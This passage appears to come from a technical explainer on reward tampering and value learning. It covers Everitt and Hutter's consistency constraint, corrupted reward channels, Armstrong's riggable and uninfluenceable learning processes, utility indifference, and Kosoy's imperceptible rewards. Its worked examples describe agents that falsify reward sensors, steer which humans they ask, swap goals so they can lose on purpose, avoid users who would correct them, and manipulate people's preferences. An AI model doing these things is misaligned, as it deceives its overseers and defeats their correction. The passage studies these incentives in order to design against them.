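The stuck sensor makes the agent's beliefs disagree, and the repair rules out actions that could lead to such a disagreement. Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that might follow, and they call such actions consistency preserving. The agent picks the allowed action with the highest value, calculated with the same formula as before.

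| Plan | Reward that B predicts | Reward that C predicts | Value by the formula | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |

The constrained agent stays neutral, as its designers would want. The proof that this works in general is short. For an allowed action, one can replace B(r | s) with C(r | s) in the expected posterior for any candidate u. Writing C(r | s, u) for 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise,

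Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

The expected posterior equals the prior, so the value of an allowed action becomes

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s)

The agent now ranks actions by the states they lead to rather than by the observed reward, using its current uncertainty about the utility function. Armstrong had called the underlying principle conservation of expected ethics, by analogy with the rule that a person can't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction.

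The agent can still learn. After it loses without falsifying its sensor, its belief in u₂ goes to 0 or 1, and only the average over those results stays at 1/3. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Falsifying the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

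The constraint is attractive because the designers only need to get two sets of probabilities from the agent and compare them. They don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, or find the sensor inside the agent's representation of the world. This could work even if the agent's internal states are as hard to read as those of a neural network.

### Tampering that the constraint misses

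The comparison can miss some tampering. Everitt and Hutter write that their example also allows a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. For the losing state, this contradicts their definition, because with the swap the agent would see 1 with probability 2/3, while C gives it probability 1/3.

But the swap would pass if the two candidates were equally likely. B and C would then both predict a 1 half the time and a −1 the other half. The agent would lose, see a 1 whenever the judge had meant −1, and become certain of the wrong utility function. The agent has no reason to do this under its values, since the loss is worth 0 with either sensor. Everitt and Hutter concede that an agent might delude itself through an allowed action, and rely on the fact that tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

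*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* gives a similar example with people. An agent that learns from human answers could build a robot that predicts what each person will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely, so the agent's average belief stays the same even though it learns the reverse of what people want.

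An agent can also have a motive to manipulate its evidence even when doing so leaves its average belief unchanged. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. While it remains undecided about its goal, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the harder thing was the right one to make, it would make only one, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Because cakes and deaths are symmetrical here, the average belief in each is one half whether or not the agent listens.

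Armstrong's remedy requires the averages to match given any fact, such as "cake is easy". The consistency constraint does this for facts that are part of the state, because it compares B and C in each state separately. If cake is easy and the source speaks, the agent's belief in cake is certain to fall from one half to zero, and checking that state would reveal the mismatch.

### When Dewey's claim holds

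In the chess example, B and C each obey probability theory, but the agent can still steer its goal because it uses B to predict the reward and C to interpret it. B includes the fact that the sensor is stuck, while C treats the reading as information from the judge.

An agent with a single joint belief about utility functions, states and sensors would not make this mistake. It would know that a stuck sensor shows a 1 whichever candidate is true. After losing and seeing the 1, it would compute

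P(u₂ | loss, stuck, 1) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) = 1/3

The agent's belief stays at the prior, and losing is worth −1/3 whatever the agent does to the sensor. Dewey's claim holds for this agent as long as the judge's utility function doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the goal were instead whatever the judge last said, the agent could change the goal by influencing the judge, even if its beliefs were coherent.

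Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, recommend a single joint belief in principle. They see its main drawback as practical. Engineers like to build systems from separate components, such as a planner and a module that learns the reward, and Bayesian reasoning over everything at once often takes too much computation.

Setting up the joint belief also requires somebody to specify how every state of the world affects the sensor, which designers may not know. In an appendix to the 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter point out that designers who could do this could have the agent maximise the expected true reward, which would probably solve the problem directly. The consistency constraint is meant for designers who can't specify how the world affects the sensor.

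### Twenty states and ten utility functions

Everitt and Hutter also tested the constraint in a small program. Its world had 20 states, one for each combination of five inner states and four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward correctly, reverse its sign, always show −3 or always show 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions, built from constants, straight lines and waves. The prior favoured simpler functions. An agent acted once, moving directly to any state it chose.

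The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent always chose from the allowed actions, and under most settings these led only to states with accurate sensors. Even the sign-reversing sensor usually failed the test, because the prior wasn't symmetrical enough for the reversal to go undetected.

The constrained agent inferred its prior C(u) from B, using two states that it was told were honest. In the chess example, if the agent predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 after an honest loss, then C(u₁) must be 2/3, because u₁ is the only candidate that gives −1. The neutral state wouldn't help, because both candidates give it 0. With ten candidate functions and only seven reward levels, no single state can separate all the candidates, but two well-chosen states were enough.

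This is mostly a check that the algebra works in a program. Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the same ten functions, so a prior that matched B was guaranteed to exist. They leave open what happens when no prior over the candidates fits the agent's predictions, or when one fits only approximately. A real agent would have to learn B from experience, but the constraint requires two sets of probabilities to be exactly equal.

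### Sensors that mislead without tampering

To find a few states where the reward sensor is accurate, designers could run the agent in situations where they are sure it isn't tampering. They would also have to assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt and Hutter call this assumption very natural, but a paper from the following year gives reasons to doubt it, including the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

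Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask whether an agent can cope with such faults by treating reward as evidence. It can't if any kind of fault is possible, because for every world there is another in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the faults produce exactly the same readings. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, just as a robot that has only notes can't tell reliable notes from reversed ones, so if it does well in one world it does badly in the other.

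They then make the problem much easier by assuming that the designers certify some states as honest, only a few of the others are faulty, the agent can move freely and stay where it likes, and many states have high true rewards. Even so, for some sets of possible worlds, an agent that maximises expected true reward can earn far less than an agent that knows which world it is in. With n uncertified states, its average shortfall per step approaches 1 − 1/n in the worst case. With ten uncertified states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

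The agent in this result settles in the state that looks best on the evidence, though in one of the possible worlds that state is among the worst. It isn't trying to deceive itself. It can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so if a faulty sensor there shows a high number, nothing ever contradicts it. This is a worst-case result, and typical faults may be less damaging, but it shows that certified states may not be enough. In the proof, all the certified states have the same low reward, so the agent learns nothing from them about the other states.

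The remedy is to let the agent receive evidence about a state while it is in a different one, such as a supervisor's evaluation of a past situation. Suppose at most q states are faulty. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get a report on each one from a certified state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the reports must be correct, so the agent can rely on the majority. With two faulty states, five reports on each state are enough. This works for faults that depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, but not if the supervisor has the same mistaken opinion everywhere.

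### More than one move

The 2016 theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, but a chess player makes many moves and should learn as it plays. The simplest extension has the agent maximise Σ_u C(u) · u(s) directly, but it would never learn if C stayed fixed. Changing C after each reward would give the agent a different goal at each step, so it would have a reason to prevent its own later learning. The constrained agent avoids this conflict because it already scores states by the beliefs it will hold after the reward.

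For longer sequences, the 2018 report describes a corruption test. The agent uses its own beliefs to predict the beliefs a separate reward-learning module will have under each plan. A plan passes only if, for every candidate, the module's expected future belief equals its current belief. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent limited to such plans gains nothing merely from changing the data the module receives.

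Without the test, the gain can be large. In one of the paper's examples, a module stores a reward for each history and uses the most recent entry. If the true reward is always below 1/2, an agent that adds an entry of 1 for its current history at every step earns more than twice as much as one that adds no false entries.

The test can also be too strict. Suppose the agent can predict exactly what the module will conclude, for instance because it knows what the judge is about to say. Then every plan that lets the module hear the judge changes the expected belief, and there may be no plan that passes. For such cases, Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under a default plan, which the designers have to choose.

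Practical agents also can't look ahead to the end of a long history. *Value learners & wireheading* describes how a value learner that plans only N steps ahead may have a reason to make itself more short-sighted, if it can change its own program. Its future self will also look N steps ahead, but from a later time, and so will care about events that the present agent ignores. The present agent would like its successor to look only N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, and so on.

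### A candidate that values the sensor

The theorem guarantees that the agent ranks actions by the states they lead to, but the sensor is part of the state, so one of the candidates might assign value to the sensor reading itself. In the chess example, this would be a third function, u₃, that gives each state the number the sensor shows in that state.

This candidate fits every reward the agent could see, whether or not its sensor has been falsified, so no reward can rule it out. If a glitch shows a 1 after a real loss, the update rules out the true function, u₁, but not u₃. If the agent became certain of u₃, the constraint would no longer stop it from falsifying its sensor. B and C would both predict a 1 from a sensor stuck at 1, so the constraint would allow the action, and the agent would give it the highest possible value.

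Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will have too little prior probability to matter. Designers could exclude them by accepting only candidates that ignore the sensor, but then they would have to identify the sensor in the agent's representation of the world, which the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

A tentative alternative is for each candidate to score every small patch of the state description by the same rule and add up the scores. The sensor would occupy only a few patches, so falsifying it could change the total only a little. This assumes that the description is laid out like the world and that the designers care about every part of the world roughly equally. The approach might suit a goal like having many happy people in many places. It suits chess less well, because a win depends on the whole board, so a patch would have to be large enough to contain the board.

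## A child who chooses which parent to ask about a career

The chess player could corrupt the evidence for its goal by tampering with a sensor. An agent that learns its goal from people can sometimes do the same by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues study this with a child who is deciding between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, R_B, but only 1 under the doctor's, R_D. A child who can guess what each parent will say therefore has a reason to ask the one more likely to say banking.

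Armstrong had earlier used the name "motivated value selection" for this problem, in which the agent's present values influence which values it acquires. A capable agent could use subtler methods than picking a parent, such as asking when people are tired, wording the question ambiguously, or first posing hypothetical cases that push people towards the answer it prefers.

### What the child believes about its parents

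The example lasts one step. The child asks the mother (M) or the father (F) and hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), so the possible histories are MB, MD, FB and FD. Hearing B makes the child certain of R_B, and hearing D makes it certain of R_D. This rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about its parents vary. BD is the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and BB, DB and DD follow the same pattern.

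Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, and gives BB and DD a probability of one half each. It can learn which of these worlds it lives in by asking either parent, and the right career was settled before it asked. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.

Now suppose the parents answer independently, so that each of the four worlds has probability 1/4. The child hears "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks, so it can't make banking more likely, and the process is unriggable. But in the world BD it would become a banker by asking its mother and a doctor by asking its father, so it can still influence its goal, though it doesn't know in which direction.

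Finally, suppose the child is certain that it lives in BD. It gets 10 by asking its mother and 1 by asking its father, so it asks its mother. This process is riggable, and the child is really choosing its career.

### The two definitions

An environment μ is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent does. The agent doesn't know μ, but its history gives it probabilities P(μ | h). A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(R | μ), from environments to goals, that yields the goal posterior after every complete history:

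P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but not which goal belongs to μ. An earlier essay, *uninfluenceable agents*, describes this using a POMDP. In that POMDP or an equivalent one, the agent is uncertain about its goal only because it is uncertain about the hidden starting state.

The definition of unriggable is purely algebraic. After a complete history h, the agent has an expected reward function e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R, the average of the candidates weighted by the posterior. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history hₘ, the sum

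Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. With independent parents, it is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. In the world BD, it is R_B for one policy and R_D for the other.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because substituting the first definition into the sum gives Σ_μ P(μ | hₘ) · e(μ), which does not depend on the policy. Here e(μ) is the expected reward function in environment μ.

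A proof by contradiction shows that the converse fails for the independent parents. Suppose some rule P(R | μ) produced the child's posterior.

1. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_B. So ½P(R_B | BB) + ½P(R_B | BD) = 1. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so P(R_B | BD) = 1.
2. After the father says "doctor", DD and BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, P(R_D | BD) = 1.
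3. The two probabilities for BD now add up to 2, which is impossible, so no such rule exists.

Unriggability also means that the agent's expected reward function forms a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Because the sum above doesn't depend on the policy, it gives every partial history hₘ its own expected reward function, e(hₘ). If the agent then takes an action a, averaging e over the observations that might follow gives the sum for a policy that starts with a, which must also equal e(hₘ). The child's expected reward function starts at ½R_B + ½R_D and moves to R_B or R_D with equal probability. Dewey claimed the martingale property for all value learners, but some don't have it.

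### A ghost and a diary

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that assigns the same probability to each observation and the same expected reward function to each history as the original does, so the same policies are optimal for both. This may require enlarging the set of possible environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

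*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the career. The ghost will possess whichever parent the child asks and answer in that parent's place. If the ghost is equally likely to favour each career, the four histories have the same probabilities as with independent parents, but the ghost's opinion now settles the goal in advance.

One can also keep the original four worlds, but some of the goals are then odd. In BB the goal has to be 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, in DD it is 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B, and in BD and DB it is an equal mixture. If the mother says "banker", the child averages the goals for BB and BD and gets exactly R_B, as required. No designer would have chosen a goal like 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, but the theorem guarantees only that the averages match.

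The two stories differ once the child can learn more. Suppose it reads in its mother's diary that she would say "banker". BB and BD are now equally likely, so asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The child has a reason to prefer asking its mother, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary, by contrast, would change both parents' expected answers equally. Strictly speaking, the definition covers every partial history, so if the mother's diary was in the house, the process was never unriggable. Unriggable but influenceable processes are therefore fragile in practice, because they depend on the agent never learning a certain fact.

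### Losing at chess on purpose

Even without a diary, an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In one example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip will decide whether it plays white or black. Its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that it plays white while wanting black to win, or the reverse.

Each goal has probability one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But swapping makes the agent learn the opposite of what its designers intended, and the agent gains a lot by doing it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games by playing honestly, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

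The theorem still provides an uninfluenceable counterpart. It could be a world where the colour that ought to win is fixed in advance, and the coin always lands so as to produce that goal, whether or not the agent makes the swap. The agent would still see heads and tails equally often. Armstrong's introduction to the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, notes that the larger set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. The equivalence offers little reassurance to designers who know that their coin is an ordinary one.

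Unriggability does rule out one kind of folly. Suppose asking the mother in the world BD costs 1 under both reward functions:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Judged by R_D | 0 | 1 |
| Judged by the goal the child learns | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward function, but the child asks its mother because it compares 9 as a banker with 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. An agent with a riggable process may not do so either, but it will under some relabelling of its reward functions that replaces each candidate with another and keeps the structure the same.

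### A robot that cooks first and chooses its goal afterwards

The child makes only one move. When an agent makes several, it also matters which of its successive goals is used to score each move. *Reward function learning* explores this with a version of the household robot that can set its own goal. The robot starts in a central square, with two uncooked pizzas to the north and a splatter of mud to the south. A lever one square to the west sets its goal to washing, and a lever two squares to the east sets it to cooking. Until the robot reaches a lever, each goal has probability one half.

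The cooking goal gives 1 for cooking both pizzas, and the washing goal gives 0.5 for washing the mud. Both deduct 0.05 per turn, except on the last turn, when the robot walks into a wall and switches off.

The value formula for learned goals scores the complete history by the goal the robot holds at the end. If the robot cooks and then switches off, it gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45. If it cooks, walks to the cooking lever and then switches off, it gets 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. The walk's only benefit is that the earlier cooking now counts in full. This is another certain sacrifice, because skipping the walk would score higher under both goals, with 0.95 instead of 0.8 under the cooking goal and −0.05 instead of −0.2 under the washing goal.

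If the robot counts only future rewards, which seems a natural way to stop this, it abandons its own plan partway through. At the start, it makes the same plan, worth 0.8. But once it has cooked and returned to the centre, the cooking is in the past, and it gains nothing from visiting the cooking lever. It now prefers to wash the mud and set its goal to washing, expecting another 0.5 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.35. If it washes first, it then has no reason to visit the washing lever either, so it switches off with both goals still equally likely and a total of 0.6. If it goes to the lever first, it ends up with the washing goal and a total of 0.25. A robot that foresaw all this would wash the mud at the outset, only to keep its later self from being tempted, and end with 0.65.

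The remaining option is to score each step by the goal the robot holds at that step. The robot then sets its goal to cooking, cooks, sets its goal to washing, and washes. This takes ten turns, nine of which carry a penalty of 0.05 each, so the total is 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05.

| What scores each step | What the robot does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The final goal | Cooks, then sets its goal to cooking | 0.8 |
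| The final goal, future steps only | Cooks, then abandons its plan | 0.6 or 0.25 |
| The goal held at that step | Sets its goal to whatever it does next | 1.05 |

The robot that switches back and forth never regrets its plans, because its rule amounts to one fixed reward function on histories. It earns the most reward by its own measure, but its behavior is also the least like learning.

If the learning process is unriggable, the choice of formula doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. *Reward function learning* shows that scoring by the final goal and scoring by the current goal then differ only by an amount that later actions can't change. This follows from the martingale property, which means that the robot's current goal is the average of the final goals it might learn. Designers can then use common training methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each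 situation by trial and error and needs rewards that can be assessed along the way.

### Compensating an agent for a change of goal

Armstrong's 2015 paper suggests a way to remove the motive for steering without asking the learning rule to satisfy any such equation. When the agent gets the signal to switch from a utility function u to another one v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

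Here E(v | u→v) is how much v the agent expects to achieve if it switches, and E(u | u→u) is how much u it would have expected to achieve if something had blocked the signal. The designers build in a tiny chance that the signal is blocked so that E(u | u→u) is well defined.

Suppose a child already wants to be a banker and expects to earn 10. A parent tells it to become a doctor, which would earn 1. When the child switches, we subtract the 1 it expects from medicine and add the 10 it expected from banking. Its expected total is then 1 − 1 + 10 = 10, the same as before, so it has no reason to avoid the parent. The −1 and +10 are constants after the switch, so the child pursues medicine exactly as it would have without them.

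Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change. But an indifferent agent has no reason to protect whatever delivers the signal, and it may build other agents that are not indifferent. It also ignores its future goal, so a child who will later want to be a doctor would give up a place at medical school today for a slight gain in banking.

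### The message that would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues have a different remedy, which turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They explain it with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write the message itself. The remedy is to make the goal whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message isn't evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

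In general, the designers pick a default policy π and let the goal in each environment be the one the agent would have learned there by following π:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

This rule maps environments to goals, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable by definition. The agent only has to work out what π would have led it to learn, and doesn't have to follow π.

The experiment used Q-learning on a small grid, with 1,000 runs of each setup. The agent starts with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody keeps a weight of one half on each goal. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would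 say, which is the correct goal in this experiment.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
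| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its rule counts only spoken answers, so it wastes time going to ask her. In the second row, it avoids both parents because it knows they would give it the less profitable goal. In the third row, it asks its father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then collects the wrong thing and gets −0.3.

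The grid shows clearly how each kind of process goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence for the remedy, because the experiment defines the correct goal as the one the counterfactual agent pursues. If the father's answer defined the correct goal instead, the standard agent in the third row would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only (5.0 − 0.5) / 2 = 2.25. Under this method, the designers choose the parent instead of the agent.

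### Rocks, diamonds and a user who can correct mistakes

Everitt and colleagues reach similar conclusions starting from a different problem, feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the data used to train or update its reward function. A riggable learning process comes close to giving the agent a motive to do this.

In another version of their grid, where the agent should gather diamonds, its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user stands on one square and will correct the function if the agent passes. Two other squares hold the settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one flips it between −1 and +1. The outcome depends on how the agent plans:

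| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will receive | Sets both settings to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, knowing that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Its present reward function, ignoring later corrections | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
| The reward function the user intends, with the correction as evidence | Goes to the user at once and gathers diamonds |
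| The reward function it would have had after simply going to the user and staying there | Works out the correction and gathers diamonds |

The last two agents learn in an uninfluenceable way. Under some assumptions, mainly that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions, their only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate people by force.

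The agent that treats corrections as evidence still depends on the designers' hand-written rule for what that evidence means. The counterfactual agent can avoid this if users react to events the same way in the real and imagined cases, because it can learn from experience how they react. But it may ignore a real correction if users notice the mistake only by seeing the agent at work, because they would not have noticed it under a default policy that does nothing.

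Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these designs, so that the agent has an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as though nobody will ever change it. The agent then has no motive to stop people from replacing that process if it causes trouble.

### Asking people who haven't made up their minds

All these remedies are easiest to apply when the people the agent asks already know what they want. *Reward function learning* concedes that anything involving human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong says three things happen when an AI asks people about their preferences: the AI learns about the people, they learn about themselves, and they form new preferences. Forming new preferences is necessary because human preferences are contradictory and incomplete, but it also gives the agent an opportunity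 to manipulate people.

A commenter there replies that the part of the system that learns values could ask whatever is most informative, without needing to predict how its questions will change people. The commenter adds that an answer the system can already predict isn't informative. Armstrong answers that a series of questions could be very informative and still lead people to agree to something terrible, such as a lobotomy. The commenter also requires that no series of questions change the expected score of any outcome. This is the same condition as unriggability, which the chess agent met.

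In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that preferences can change. In one example, an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but after that he rates each further step at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

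They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. One objective uses the preferences people would have had without the AI, much like a counterfactual learner, but it can still cause harm. Derek, another character, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life, and without the AI he would never try it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there unhappily, even though it hasn't influenced which goal it serves.

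Another of the eight allows only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. Outside a formal model, it can also be hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a system that people already use.

An uninfluenceable process also needs a rule from environments to goals, and the definition accepts any rule. *Reward function learning* notes that "ask the infant", who answers at random, is as uninfluenceable as "ask the adult". *Learning and manipulating learning* adds an example with two guards, one truthful and one a liar. An agent that takes one guard's word without checking is learning properly in the formal sense, because the answer reflects a fact about that guard. An agent that first works out which guard is truthful might not be, because it can leave without asking if it becomes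 nearly sure that this guard will give an inconvenient answer. The definitions therefore accept the careless plan but not the more sensible one. Armstrong's explanation is that observable facts don't determine preferences by themselves, which is again the grounding problem.

A critic commenting on the same essay thinks this line of mathematics is probably a dead end. The critic imagines an agent whose reward function counts its teacher's smiles and never changes. The learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong motive to drug the teacher. This is a fair objection to the name "uninfluenceable", which suggests more protection than the property gives. It doesn't affect the theorems, and Armstrong had already listed unchanging goals as an example of an uninfluenceable process that isn't good. The critic would prefer models that represent the teacher's mind separately from the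 rest of the world, as Everitt and colleagues do with the user's feedback.

Work since then has mostly restated the problem for more capable agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning theory places the source of rewards outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores a general-purpose agent's rewards is inside it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a result much like Africa and Ting's, that an optimal agent in a POMDP will rewire its rewards if this guarantees more than any legitimate reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goal as one more thing to influence. This fits the agent that flips both settings in the grid, but several of the other designs there give the agent no such incentive.

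Armstrong suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, and should try to measure and limit it. Some compromise like this looks unavoidable. Designers who might have made a mistake will want to be able to modify the learning process while it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable. One possible measure of rigging is the difference between the expected reward functions under two policies, which the 2020 paper uses to explain its theorem. For the child with its mother's diary, the probability of banking is 1 if it asks her and one half if it asks its father. But this measure is zero for the chess agent that swaps its goals and loses on purpose, so a limit on rigging would need a separate safeguard against such reversals.

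## A reward the agent can measure only by experiment

The child in the career example can learn its goal just by asking a question. An agent may also know what it wants but be unable to see whether it is getting it. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) studies agents that earn reward at every step without perceiving it. They can estimate the reward only through experiments, which may require giving something up. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually won't see the result, though a person could go and check.

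### Two worlds that look the same

Sometimes the agent has no way to check its reward. In Kosoy's first example, the agent begins in a state worth 1/2 and can then move between a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. It has two actions, + and −, and always receives the same blank observation. Under one hypothesis, + leads to the good state and − to the bad one. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent knows the reward of each state, and no mistake is permanent.

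It still can't learn which action is right. Every history consists of its own actions and a row of blanks, and both hypotheses give the blanks probability 1. If each hypothesis starts at 0.5, then after any history h

P(+ is good | h) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

The agent expects a reward of 1/2 per step whatever it does, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 1 per step after the first step. This shortfall is called regret, and here it stays at 1/2 per step forever.

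Kosoy measures regret with the true reward because using its expected value given the history, as in the designs that compute reward from beliefs, would hide this failure. The substitution would not change the agent's choices, since the expected totals are equal. But the expected reward is always 1/2 in this example, so the agent would appear to be doing as well as anyone could.

### States defined by what experiments would show

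The trouble comes from giving different rewards to two states that differ only in their labels. To fix this, Kosoy defines a state by the observations that every possible experiment on it would produce. If no experiment could distinguish two states, they count as one state and get one reward.

Formally, an instrumental state μ gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each observation o, for every history h that could follow and every next action a. An instrumental reward function gives each such state a number R(μ), and it has to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that two states get nearly the same reward if their predictions nearly agree for all experiments up to some sufficient length. Affine means that, for any probability p,

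R(pμ + (1 − p)μ′) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(μ′)

To see why this second condition is needed, suppose an agent can look into a box only once before the box disappears. A lamp inside is on with probability p. If the reward were p², a box with p = 1/2 would be worth 1/4, but a fair lottery between a box whose lamp is certainly on and one whose lamp is certainly off would be worth (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2. No experiment could distinguish the two cases, because the agent sees light half the time in both. If the reward were p, both would be worth 1/2.

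An experiment, in this setting, is a policy π that stops at some point with probability 1 in every environment, together with a rule r that scores the finite history it produces. Its average score in state μ is

R(μ) = Σₕ P(h | μ, π) · r(h)

Kosoy proves that every experiment with bounded scores defines a continuous affine reward in this way. She also proves that every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment whose individual scores lie between −2 and 2. So the agent can get an unbiased estimate of any such reward. For the lamp, it looks once and scores 1 if it sees light.

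A single run of the experiment can give an estimate that is far off. It also estimates the reward of the state in which the experiment began, which the experiment may destroy. Kosoy illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to have paperclips, and which has access to a closed box. Levers on the outside control manipulators that bend scrap metal inside, while a few mice run around and disrupt the work. The sounds from the box give only hints. The machine can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin whatever they had made. It has to open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work, but keep it closed most of the time so that there are paperclips in the box.

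Rewards can be imperceptible even when the agent sees the whole state. Another of Kosoy's examples is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the colour and position of every ball, but doesn't know at first which metal is heavier, so it has to weigh some.

For worlds like the robot's, with visible states and no traps, Kosoy proves that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, provided the experiments have a bounded expected length. The main term of the bound shrinks with the cube root of 1 − γ, up to a logarithm, where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. When rewards are visible, it shrinks with the square root instead. If 1 − γ falls a thousandfold, the cube root falls by a factor of 10 and the square root by about 32. The rate is presumably slower because the agent spends time weighing balls instead of sorting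 them. She left worlds with hidden states for later work.

### What no experiment could reveal

This framework excludes any goal that depends on a difference no experiment could detect. Kosoy compares such a goal to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not it exists. The excluded goals can also include more ordinary ones. If the agent in the diamond grid could never remove the fake diamonds from its lens, an instrumental reward would have to be the same whether or not there were real diamonds, even though the designers would still care about the difference.

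A reward can also meet the conditions without being what the designers want. The robot that paints its lens blue has an instrumental reward, because "take a picture and score 1 if it is blue" is a valid experiment. Designers still have to choose an experiment that measures what they want. Kosoy leaves open how best to extend a reward written for one world model to other models.

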